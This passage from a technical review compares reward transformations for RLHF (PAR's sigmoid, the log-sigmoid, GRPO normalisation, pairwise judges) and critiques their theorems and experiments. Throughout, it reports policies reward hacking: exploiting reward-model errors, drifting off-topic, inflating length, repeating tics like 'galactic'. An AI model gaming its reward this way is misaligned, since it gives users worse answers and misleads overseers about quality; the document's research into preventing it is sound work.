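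Fu and colleagues justify their choice with three design principles. The reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off, and depend on the centred score. Centred scores average about zero at the start of training, where the sigmoid is steepest.

They also considered other curves with this shape, including σ(2z), σ(3z) and the hyperbolic tangent, where z is the centred score. The hyperbolic tangent equals 2σ(2z) − 1, so it is a steeper sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. None of these equals the Bradley–Terry win probability. But subtracting the reference's reward corrects only the zero point of the scores, not their scale, so a steeper curve could fit real preferences better if the reward model's score gaps are too small, and a shallower one could if they are too large.

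### The two theorems about PAR

Fu and colleagues support PAR with two theorems about variance. The first concerns the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from some token to the end of the response. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and so

Var(return) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

The paper uses this bound to explain why the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. But the experiments used γ = 1, where the bound is infinite. Even at γ = 0.95, the upper bound on the variance would be 400.

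A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The sigmoid reward arrives once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 1 its contribution to the return has a variance of at most 0.25. The KL penalty adds a separate term.

Rewards that don't use the sigmoid can also satisfy both bounds. Examples are the raw reward clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and a constant reward of 0.5, from which a policy would learn nothing. Low variance is useful only if it is low relative to the differences in reward between responses. Multiplying every reward by 0.01 divides the variance by 10,000, but it also makes those differences 100 times smaller.

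In the second theorem, a noisy judge gives each response a label B, which is 1 with probability σ(z) and 0 otherwise. A policy could train on B directly, using the gradient estimate B ∇log π(y|x). Fu and colleagues prove that, among all rewards whose average for a given prompt and response is σ(z), σ(z) itself gives the gradient estimate with the lowest variance.

The proof splits the variance of the gradient estimate into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompt and response and is the same for every reward in the comparison, because all the rewards have the same average. The other comes from randomness in the reward once the prompt and response are fixed. This second part is zero for σ(z) and positive for B. At a win probability of 0.8, for instance, the label B has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

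The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the mean of a noisy label is less noisy than the label. The same proof works for any other function. For example, if a judge returned the centred score plus zero-mean noise, the centred score would be the lowest-variance reward with the same average. The theorem compares only rewards that average σ(z), so it cannot show that σ(z) is a better objective than the centred score or the log-sigmoid.

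Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* and name it after Rao–Blackwellization, the classical method behind it. They study language models that recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. The existing training method scored each list of recommendations against the titles suggested by one randomly chosen user, and on the film data this random choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging over all the users who replied removes this noise without changing the expected update, as long as the scale of the advantages stays fixed.

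Ordinary training with a reward model has no such random draw to remove, because the model gives the same response the same score every time. PAR replaces that fixed score with another fixed number. The second theorem would apply if PAR were compared with training on a single win-or-lose verdict for each response.

### Slopes above and below the reference

The slope of each function, which is the rate at which the training reward rises with the centred score z, gives a more direct comparison. The slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) for the sigmoid and 1 − σ(z) for the log-sigmoid.

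| Centred score | Win probability | Slope of the centred score | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope of the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's slope equals the log-sigmoid's slope times the win probability. When a response scores well above the reference, the win probability is close to 1, so the two functions have almost the same slope. Both saturate there, so raising the policy's scores further adds little.

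The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid differ for responses that score below the reference. The sigmoid is as flat at −4 as it is at 4, so a policy whose responses to a hard prompt all score about −4 gets little reward for improving them. It gains more from the same improvement on prompts where its responses score close to the reference. The log-sigmoid has a slope near 1 for bad responses, so improving them increases it almost as much as it increases the raw reward.

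Fu and colleagues' own reasoning only partly supports the sigmoid on this point. They observed that optimising in the low-reward region is considerably safer than in the high-reward region, and concluded that the shaped reward should grow rapidly at first. The sigmoid grows rapidly only near the reference, whereas the log-sigmoid grows fastest where rewards are lowest.

A disadvantage of the log-sigmoid is that it has no lower limit. A response with a centred score of −20 receives a reward of about −20, which violates the principle that rewards should be bounded. A critic trained on such rewards must occasionally predict large negative values, while PAR's rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

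### How far the best policy can move

A bounded reward also limits how far the best policy can move from the SFT model. Dividing the best policy's probability for a response by the SFT model's gives

π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) = exp( u(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(u/β) over the SFT model's responses. If u lies between 0 and 1, then exp(u/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average Z(x). The ratio is therefore smallest when the numerator is 1 and Z(x) is exp(1/β), and largest when the values are the other way round:

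exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

With β = 1, no response can become more than 2.72 times or less than 0.37 times as likely as it was under the starting model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a related reward, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the new one. If scores never tie, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the normalizing constant Z is the same for all prompts. At β = 1, each response then becomes between 0.58 and 1.58 times as likely as it was.

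The raw reward has no such limit. Azar and colleagues made a related argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), whose method is not PAR despite the title, summarises their claim that DPO overfits to almost certain preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. The log odds grow without limit as a win probability approaches 1, so no fixed β can keep the policy close to the reference policy.

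The log-sigmoid is bounded only from above. It can make a bad response arbitrarily unlikely, but the SFT model's win rate against the reference limits how much more likely a good response can become. If the SFT model's responses beat the reference half the time on average and β is at most 1, a response can become at most 2^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the SFT model.

These limits can protect against errors in the reward model. Suppose every response to a prompt scores the same as the reference, except for one meaningless response that the reward model mistakenly scores 20 points higher. The SFT model writes this response once in a million attempts. The table shows how often the best policy would write it.

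| β | Centred score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.015% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 2.2% | 51% |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

How much protection the bound provides depends on β. Fu and colleagues used 0.005, which makes the upper limit exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, too high to provide any practical protection.

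Saturation can still help at β = 0.005 if the policy can produce acceptable responses that score well above the reference. Raising a centred score from 5 to 10 multiplies a response's relative odds by exp(1000) under the raw reward, but by only 3.8 under the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid. Neither function stops the policy from moving far from the SFT model, but under both, the policy gains little from extreme scores once it can reach high ones.

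Comparing rewards at the same KL coefficient β can mislead, because the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid shrink the differences between responses, so the same β acts as a stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues needed smaller values of β for the log-sigmoid than for raw rewards to reach the same distance from the SFT model.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Fu et al. and Matrenok et al. both show that when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it cancels any positive factor that all the rewards in the group share. A nonlinear function can still have an effect after the division, because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between those rewards.

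Consider three groups of three responses, where the centred scores within each group are one point apart. Without a nonlinear function, the advantages in every group are −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

| Centred scores | Standard deviation of the sigmoid rewards | Advantages with the sigmoid | Advantages with the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.017 | −1.36, 0.35, 1.01 | −1.36, 0.36, 1.01 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.189 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.31, 0.19, 1.12 |
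| −5, −4, −3 | 0.017 | −1.01, −0.35, 1.36 | −1.23, 0.01, 1.22 |

The curve's shape still shows in the gaps between responses. In the first group, both functions narrow the gap between the two best responses and widen the gap below them. In the last group, the sigmoid does the opposite, and the log-sigmoid hardly changes the raw pattern.

The division removes the overall shrinkage. The sigmoid rewards in the first and last groups vary 11 times less than those in the middle group, so without the division those groups would have much less influence on training. With it, all three groups have advantages of about the same size, so saturation no longer directs training away from prompts on which the policy already beats the reference easily. The bound on the best policy also no longer applies, because it assumes that the reward between 0 and 1 enters the objective undivided.

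*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether training uses the centred score, the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid.

Restoring small differences to full size can also amplify noise. Li and colleagues give the example of a title that only one of 40 Reddit users suggested. If just one list in the group includes it and the others get no reward, the division gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 users had suggested the title. One of their training runs with averaged rewards diverged under this scaling, but another, which also controlled list length, trained normally.

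*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same point about Bradley–Terry rewards: when scores are noisy and close together, dividing by their standard deviation turns tiny differences into advantages of about 1. In its experiments with such a reward, removing the division improved both the quality and diversity of responses. Removing it would also let the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid reduce the influence of prompts where every response already scores far above the reference.

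## What happened when models were trained on these scores?

Two groups ran the main training experiments. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained policies on the log-sigmoid and got better responses than with the raw reward at every distance from the SFT model. Fu and colleagues trained on the sigmoid, which they called PAR, and found that it delayed reward hacking but did not raise the policy's peak performance during training. Few other groups have tested either function since.

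### The log-sigmoid at equal distances from the SFT model

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a separate reward model for each quality on half of the data and kept the other half for reinforcement learning. Each reward model was a T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data.

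The reference for harmlessness was again a canned refusal, and the reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the SFT model's rewards. To estimate that percentile, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the responses' rewards. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the mean.

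They repeated each experiment with six or eight strengths (β) of the KL penalty to compare policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model. For helpfulness, β ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid.

A policy can exploit the errors of the reward model it trains on, so two other models judged the responses. The first was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A response won if T5-XXL scored it above a set percentile of the SFT model's responses, the 85th for helpfulness and the 95th for harmlessness. The second judge, a medium-sized PaLM 2, compared each response with a random response from the SFT model. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

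The policies trained on the log-sigmoid won more often than those trained on the raw reward, under both judges and at every KL distance. The T5-XXL result for helpfulness is weaker evidence than the PaLM 2 result, for two reasons that don't apply to PaLM 2. The T5-XXL evaluation measures how often a response beats the 85th percentile, which is almost exactly what the log-sigmoid trains the policy to do. T5-XXL was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, so it may share some of that model's errors.

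At matched KL distances, the log-sigmoid policies produced fewer responses with very high rewards and fewer with very low ones, as the curve's shape would suggest. A narrower spread of rewards does not show that the responses are better, so Wang and colleagues compared the training reward with T5-XXL's score for the same responses. When the training reward was high, it overstated T5-XXL's score by less after training on the log-sigmoid.

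They also counted two habits that reward models tend to overvalue. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward often formatted their responses as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told the user to consult a professional. Both habits were much less common in policies trained with the log-sigmoid. The researchers found the second habit by sorting a raw-reward policy's responses into topics, then counted it by searching all the policies' responses for seven words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". This method could not have found a habit that only the log-sigmoid policies had developed.

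Adding the two log-sigmoids worked better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards for optimizing both qualities at once. This was true both for PPO and for picking the best of up to 191 sampled responses.

### PAR after one epoch and at its best

Fu and colleagues built the policy, the reward model and the critic from Gemma2-2B, an open-weight Google model with two billion parameters. They used about 33,000 training examples from Ultrafeedback-Binarized and, in separate runs, 43,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test pairs. PPO made one pass through the prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and ten reference responses per prompt from the SFT model.

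The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's ten times during the epoch, on at most 256 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers then ran two public benchmarks with the same judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate, here against the SFT model, and its length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long responses. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

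The comparison covered eight alternatives to PAR, one of which was PPO on the raw reward. Four transformed the reward: standardising it with a running mean and standard deviation, clipping it to within one standard deviation of the running mean, rescaling it by the running minimum and maximum ("min-max"), and applying the log-sigmoid. The other three changed the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models (five here), ODIN learns length and quality separately, and the third adds a penalty on squared rewards.

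The table combines the two sets of results for the Ultrafeedback runs. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the test set during the epoch.

| Method | AlpacaEval, after one epoch (%) | AlpacaEval, best (%) | MT-Bench, after one epoch | MT-Bench, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 70.5 | 1.93 | 4.94 |
| Standardised | 0.0 | 69.9 | 1.51 | 4.90 |
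| Clipped | 0.0 | 70.6 | 1.26 | 4.92 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.88 | 4.81 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 | 4.82 | 4.89 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 70.0 | 4.73 | 4.83 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 | 1.36 | 5.06 |
| Squared-reward penalty | 0.0 | 69.4 | 1.45 | 4.74 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 | 5.06 | 4.93 |

After one epoch, PAR had the highest score on both benchmarks, and five of the nine methods had collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one collapsed policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. Another praised Caribbean beaches when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas.

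All nine methods score between 69% and 72% on AlpacaEval at their best checkpoints, and PAR ranks seventh. These differences are too small to rank the methods. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and PAR's final checkpoint scores higher than the one selected as its best. Fu and colleagues list as a limitation that PAR's peak is no higher than the other methods'.

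PAR's advantage is therefore that it delays reward hacking, and how much that helps depends on how a team monitors training. A team that regularly tests checkpoints with a reliable judge could stop early and get an equally good model from the raw reward. PAR is more useful to a team that cannot test so often, because stopping late harms the model much less with PAR.

After one epoch, PAR's AlpacaEval win rate is 3.8 percentage points higher than min-max scaling's with length control and 4.4 points higher without it (75.4% against 70.9%). These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that PAR's win rate is at least 5 points higher than its competitors'.

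### How much of the gain comes from a weaker reward?

The runs with the raw, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards all began reward hacking when the reward model's average score reached about 6. With PAR and min-max scaling, the score never passed that level during the epoch. PAR may have avoided reward hacking partly because its score rose more slowly.

The reward can be made to climb more slowly without a reference or a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues showed that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the reward at 5 reduced reward hacking with the raw reward. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so at the same KL coefficient, PAR's reward is at most a quarter as strong relative to the penalty as the raw reward. Min-max scaling also shrinks the reward, by dividing it by its range. It is linear and uses no reference, yet it came within four points of PAR.

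The researchers compared the methods at one KL coefficient, whereas Wang and colleagues compared theirs at equal distances from the SFT model. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of PAR's advantage over the raw reward comes from the shape of the curve and how much from the smaller reward.

A longer run gives some evidence for the curve. Fu and colleagues continued training for a second epoch with the three methods that had the best final scores. The win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. On Anthropic's data, PAR also kept a high win rate through the single epoch they ran. Fu and colleagues expect that any of these methods would lead to reward hacking if training went on long enough.

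The log-sigmoid's poor final result came under different conditions from the 2024 experiments, which it seems to contradict. The smallest KL coefficient that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness was about 0.02, four times the 0.005 in the PAR experiments, although the two reward models may have had different scales. The policy with the poor result also still scored higher than the SFT model on MT-Bench, so it had not collapsed completely.

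PAR and the log-sigmoid also used different references. PAR used the rewards of ordinary responses from the SFT model, while the log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of those rewards. A higher reference makes the curve flatten later, which gives the policy more incentive to reach the high scores where hacking began. Testing both functions with the same references would show whether the sigmoid itself is safer.

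Two other studies support the idea of limiting the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) studied ARGS, which uses a reward model to steer a language model's output during generation, without training the language model. With an unbounded reward, stronger steering raised the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the steered output at least as good as the unsteered output in less than 40% of comparisons. Bounding the reward reduced this problem. *InfAlign* (2024) replaced each reward with a calibrated score between 0 and 1, based on how the response ranks among the starting model's responses, and also reported less reward hacking.

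### When predicted and judged win rates diverge

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted win probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as training progressed. For the methods that left the reward model unchanged, the two agreed well at first, but the judged win rate dropped suddenly once the predicted win probability passed about 0.8. For the three methods that changed the reward model, the predictions did not match the verdicts at any stage.

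A win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.39. Wang and colleagues used win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 to illustrate their doubts about reward models, but in these experiments the predictions failed at much lower probabilities.

PAR kept the predicted win probability from rising far enough for the drop to occur. But the sigmoid is still fairly steep at 0.8. Its slope there is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 64% of its maximum, so the policy still gains from raising the score. One of the steeper curves that Fu and colleagues considered, σ(3z), would have only about 6% of its maximum slope at the same point.

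The 0.8 figure comes from one small reward model, one policy and one judge, and another combination could fail at a lower or higher score. The policies were also trained against the reward model, so they may have learned to exploit its errors. A predicted win probability of 0.9 may be accurate for a response from the SFT model, which wasn't trained against the reward model.

### Removing the reference

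Both groups also tried their functions without a reference. Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid directly to the raw helpfulness reward, so the curve bent at zero on every prompt. The resulting policy did worse than one trained on the raw reward. Centring alone had made no difference, so centring and the log-sigmoid helped only when used together.

Fu and colleagues got a similar result with the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which both led to higher win rates with centred scores than with raw ones. Even a single reference response per prompt was much better than none. The researchers also tested σ(3(z − 3)), a curve that is steepest at a centred score of 3. Its slope at a centred score of zero is about 0.0004, so early improvements barely raised the policy's reward. Win rates were low early in training, and reward hacking followed later.

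These experiments show that it matters where the curve bends, but not that each prompt needs its own reference. A raw score of zero is arbitrary for the whole dataset as well as for each prompt. If the SFT model's responses average a raw score of 3, for instance, their sigmoid is about 0.95, and training begins on the flat part of the curve. Subtracting 3 from every score would fix that without any per-prompt references. Neither group reports testing this, so the experiments do not show how much of the harm came from a badly placed zero and how much came from offsets that differ between prompts.

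A fixed threshold has worked in at least one case. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. The transformation used a threshold of zero for every prompt, doubling harmlessness rewards below it and replacing each reward r above it with log(1 + r). A larger Gemma model compared the resulting policy with one trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformation won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

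The 75% excludes ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61%. Doubling the negative rewards contributed more to the result than flattening rewards above the threshold. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the flattening, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. The doubling also gives harmlessness more weight than it has in the plain sum. The experiment shows that a constant threshold can be good enough for one reward model and dataset, but it provides little evidence about saturation.

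A sigmoid can fail even when a score of zero has a fixed meaning. The reward models in *SHIFT* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, are binary classifiers, so zero means the same thing for every video, unlike in a Bradley–Terry model. But many scores were so far from zero that the sigmoid put them all close to 0 or 1. The differences within each group almost disappeared, and training stalled. The researchers used the raw scores instead and clipped the advantages. Using references from the starting model avoids this problem at the beginning of training.

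In *Echo-N1* (2025), which covers training for empathetic dialogue, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was a raw score. Rewarding the predicted probability of beating a reference answer delayed it. This change introduced the reference and the sigmoid together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

### Training without a critic

PAR made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues trained the same Gemma model with groups of five responses and saw no reward hacking even with the raw reward. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the reward model's scores. PAR was slightly better than the raw reward in the later stages. Fu and colleagues suggest that GRPO was stable because it has no critic for large rewards to destabilise.

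Two later studies found reward hacking without a critic, so its absence is not enough to prevent the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on raw Bradley–Terry scores. It used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Over 200 steps, the reward kept rising while independent measures of quality peaked and then fell:

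| Task and benchmark | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 54.8 |

By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These policies got worse gradually, while the Gemma model trained with PPO had collapsed to a win rate of 0.1%. A critic may therefore worsen the failure without causing it. To counter the failure, the study used penalties that another language model wrote during training. It did not test the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid.

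*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO and with a related algorithm, DPPO, using an open-weight reward model. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, so the researchers reported results from step 150, although training had continued to at least step 450.

### An independent test of PAR

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with baselines that included PAR. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on mathematics problems. The dialogue scores run from 0 to 1 and come from another language model, Qwen-MAX.

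| Task and model size | GRPO | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, 4 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% |

The mathematics results provide no evidence about the effect of the sigmoid. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each group contains at most two different rewards. If every response in the group has the same references, PAR changes those two rewards to two other numbers in the same order, and GRPO's normalisation then produces the same advantages as before. The differences of −0.5 and +0.2 points are therefore probably variation between training runs.

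The dialogue results have a similar problem. The reward model, ArmoRM, gives scores on a very small scale. For the smaller policy, the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.051 before reinforcement learning to 0.084 after training with PAR. The centred score after training is therefore about 0.03, and its sigmoid is 0.508. The sigmoid is almost linear in this range. Even at a centred score of 0.3, its slope is within 3% of the maximum. GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant shift or scaling of the reward, so PAR should have produced almost the same training as the raw reward.

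The gains of 0.014 and 0.009 are unlikely to come from PAR unless Zhou and colleagues scaled up the scores before applying the sigmoid. A sigmoid only limits high rewards if the reward model's scores are spread widely enough to reach the sigmoid's flat parts. Bradley–Terry training usually produces such a spread because it fits score differences to log odds. If a reward model uses another scale, its scores would first need to be multiplied by a suitable constant.

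Other recent comparisons include neither PAR nor the log-sigmoid. One of them, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), tested a method that gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. It compared this method with a variant of GRPO and three other defences against reward hacking. Zhou and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model, twice the size of the one used to develop PAR, but their experiments probably never reached the part of the curve where PAR is supposed to help.

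## What if a judge compares the two responses directly?

A pairwise judge reads the policy's response and the reference response together and picks the better one. Its verdict, or the probability it gives that verdict, can serve as the reward, so neither response needs its own score. One team found that training on a judge's verdicts avoided the reward hacking that a scalar reward model caused, and another trained better policies by counting a judge's verdicts, but neither team isolated the cause of its result. A judge's preferences don't have to fit the Bradley–Terry model, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In that case, the response that earns the highest reward depends on the reference.

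### From a comparison to a reward

Training with a pairwise judge usually takes these steps:

1. Before training, the developers prepare a reference response for each prompt.
2. The policy writes one or more new responses to the prompt.
3. The judge, which is itself a language model, receives the prompt, one new response and the reference. The two responses carry the labels A and B.
4. The judge gives its verdict as a single token, A or B, often after writing out its reasoning.
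5. The training software turns the verdict into a number. This can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the probability that the judge gave to the new response's label.

A judge that compares the two responses directly doesn't score them separately, so there is no prompt offset to remove. The judge can also use information it would miss when scoring each response alone. For example, if the responses give different dates for the same event, the judge can work out which date is right.

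*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory MiniMax on its reasoning model, describes this method for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. The developers generated candidate references with several models and chose among them with a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records. During training, the judge gave each new response 1 if it was better than the reference, 0 if it was similar and −1 if it was worse.

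Rewards like these are coarse. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses and gives each a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If four win, each winner gets an advantage of 1 and each loser −1. If seven win, each winner gets 0.38 and the loser −2.65. If all eight win, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Echo-N1*, which trains a model for empathetic conversation, therefore discards prompts on which the policy already beats the reference consistently.

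### Swapping the order

Language-model judges often favour a response because of its position. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log odds of the response labelled A. If the two responses are equally good, the judge prefers the one labelled A with probability 0.73. When the labels are swapped, it prefers that same response with probability 0.27, and averaging the two probabilities gives the correct 0.5.

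Averaging the two probabilities is less exact when one response is better. If the new response's log odds of winning should be 1, its win probability should be 0.73. The biased judge gives it 0.88 when it is shown as A and 0.50 when it is shown as B, which average to 0.69. Averaging the log odds instead gives 1, which converts back to 0.73.

Swapping doubles the number of queries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, assigned the labels at random instead, which turns a consistent bias into noise. They also repeated some comparisons eight times and took the majority verdict. The paper describes the inputs as identical across repeats. If that includes the order of the responses, voting reduced random variation but not position bias.

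Developers can also address the bias when they build the judge. MiniMax's developers checked the judge's training data for judgements that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. The *Echo-N1* team counted a judge as correct on a test pair only if it chose the right response in both orders. Its 32-billion-parameter judge passed 93.3% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for the general-purpose model it started from. Guessing at random would pass 25%, and always choosing A would pass none.

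### WorldPM with and without a reference answer

The raw scores in the *Echo-N1* comparison described earlier came from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model that the team fine-tuned on the judge's preference data. When the team instead rewarded the predicted probability of beating a reference chosen from the high-scoring responses in that data, reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples rather than about 3,000.

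Without the reference, responses rapidly grew longer as the reward rose. The team traced this to preference data in which the preferred responses were usually longer. Subtracting a reference's score cannot remove this bias, and the sigmoid can only reduce the gain from extra length once a response scores well above the reference.

The team then replaced WorldPM's probability with a win-or-lose reward, and reward hacking began even later. With a scalar model, this reward is 0 if the response scores below the reference and 1 if it scores above, so raising the score further earns nothing more. The delay fits the earlier evidence that limiting the reward for very high scores slows reward hacking.

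With the pairwise judge, the reward grew steadily and the team saw no such hacking. But the experiment does not show that comparing responses directly was the reason, because the judge differed from WorldPM in other ways too. It reasoned before answering, and its references were Gemini 2.5 Pro responses rated only 3 out of 5.

WorldPM was more accurate than the judge on fixed test pairs, choosing the preferred response in 98.0% of them. The judge's 93.3% comes from a stricter test, because its answer can depend on the order of the two responses, while a scalar model like WorldPM gives the same answer in either order. A policy still learned to exploit WorldPM despite its high accuracy on existing responses.

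Pairwise judges can have a length bias too. MiniMax's judges preferred longer responses regardless of the quality of the reasoning. More varied training data and adversarial examples often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this, so the developers had to monitor response length during training and recalibrate the judge whenever responses grew longer without getting better.

### Why probabilities collapse after reasoning

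A judge's probability could show whether a comparison was close, which a bare verdict cannot. This works poorly when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning normally reaches a conclusion and the verdict token only repeats it. If c stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of choosing A is

P(A) = Σ_c P(c) P(A | c)

The software usually reads P(A | c) for a single sampled line of reasoning c, and that number is close to 0 or 1. If the judge's reasoning favours A 70% of the time, a single query will return a probability near 1 or near 0, but almost never 0.7. The uncertainty comes from which reasoning the judge writes, so measuring it requires repeated queries.

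Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this collapse in a related model that rated one response at a time after reasoning. Its probabilities were below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%.

The same researchers trained a judge and a scalar reward model on 40,500 human comparisons, and also gave the judge the annotators' written explanations. The judge was much better at ranking pairs of responses, but using its probabilities as rewards produced only slightly better policies. With reward models of three billion parameters, the policy trained with the judge had a 31.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

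### Counting the references a response beats

RRC, short for ranking-based reward construction, uses only the judge's verdicts. It compares each response with several references for the same prompt and sets

reward = α × (number of references beaten)

The main experiments used eight references per prompt and an α of 0.1, so rewards ranged from 0 to 0.8. Each verdict is only a win or a loss, but the number of wins can separate good responses from better ones because the references differ in quality. However, a response that narrowly beats all eight gets the same reward as one that beats them easily. Another version of RRC uses no references and counts how many of the other sampled responses each response beats.

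The table shows results for a Llama policy that reasons before answering and was trained with eight-billion-parameter reward models. Arena-Hard v2 is a set of 500 difficult user queries. The Arena-Hard v2 and AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's responses, with GPT-5 as the final evaluator.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
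| None (SFT model) | 27.4 | 6.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Judge's probability, after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Judge's probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 |
| Wins against the other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against references | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Wins against references, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Counting wins against references raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 points over the better probability-based reward, and voting added another 1.9. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and up to 1.4 on Arena-Hard, so any single difference is uncertain. The same pattern appeared with smaller reward models and with a Qwen policy, so chance is a less likely explanation.

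Because these figures come from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, they show that RRC reached a higher peak during training, but not whether it delays reward hacking. Fu and colleagues did not find a higher peak with PAR.

The two rewards also used different references. The probability-based reward used one, the current policy's response when it picks the most likely token at each step. RRC used eight responses from a fixed policy, which the paper argues gives a more stable standard. RRC's gain could therefore come from having more references or keeping them fixed, rather than from counting verdicts.

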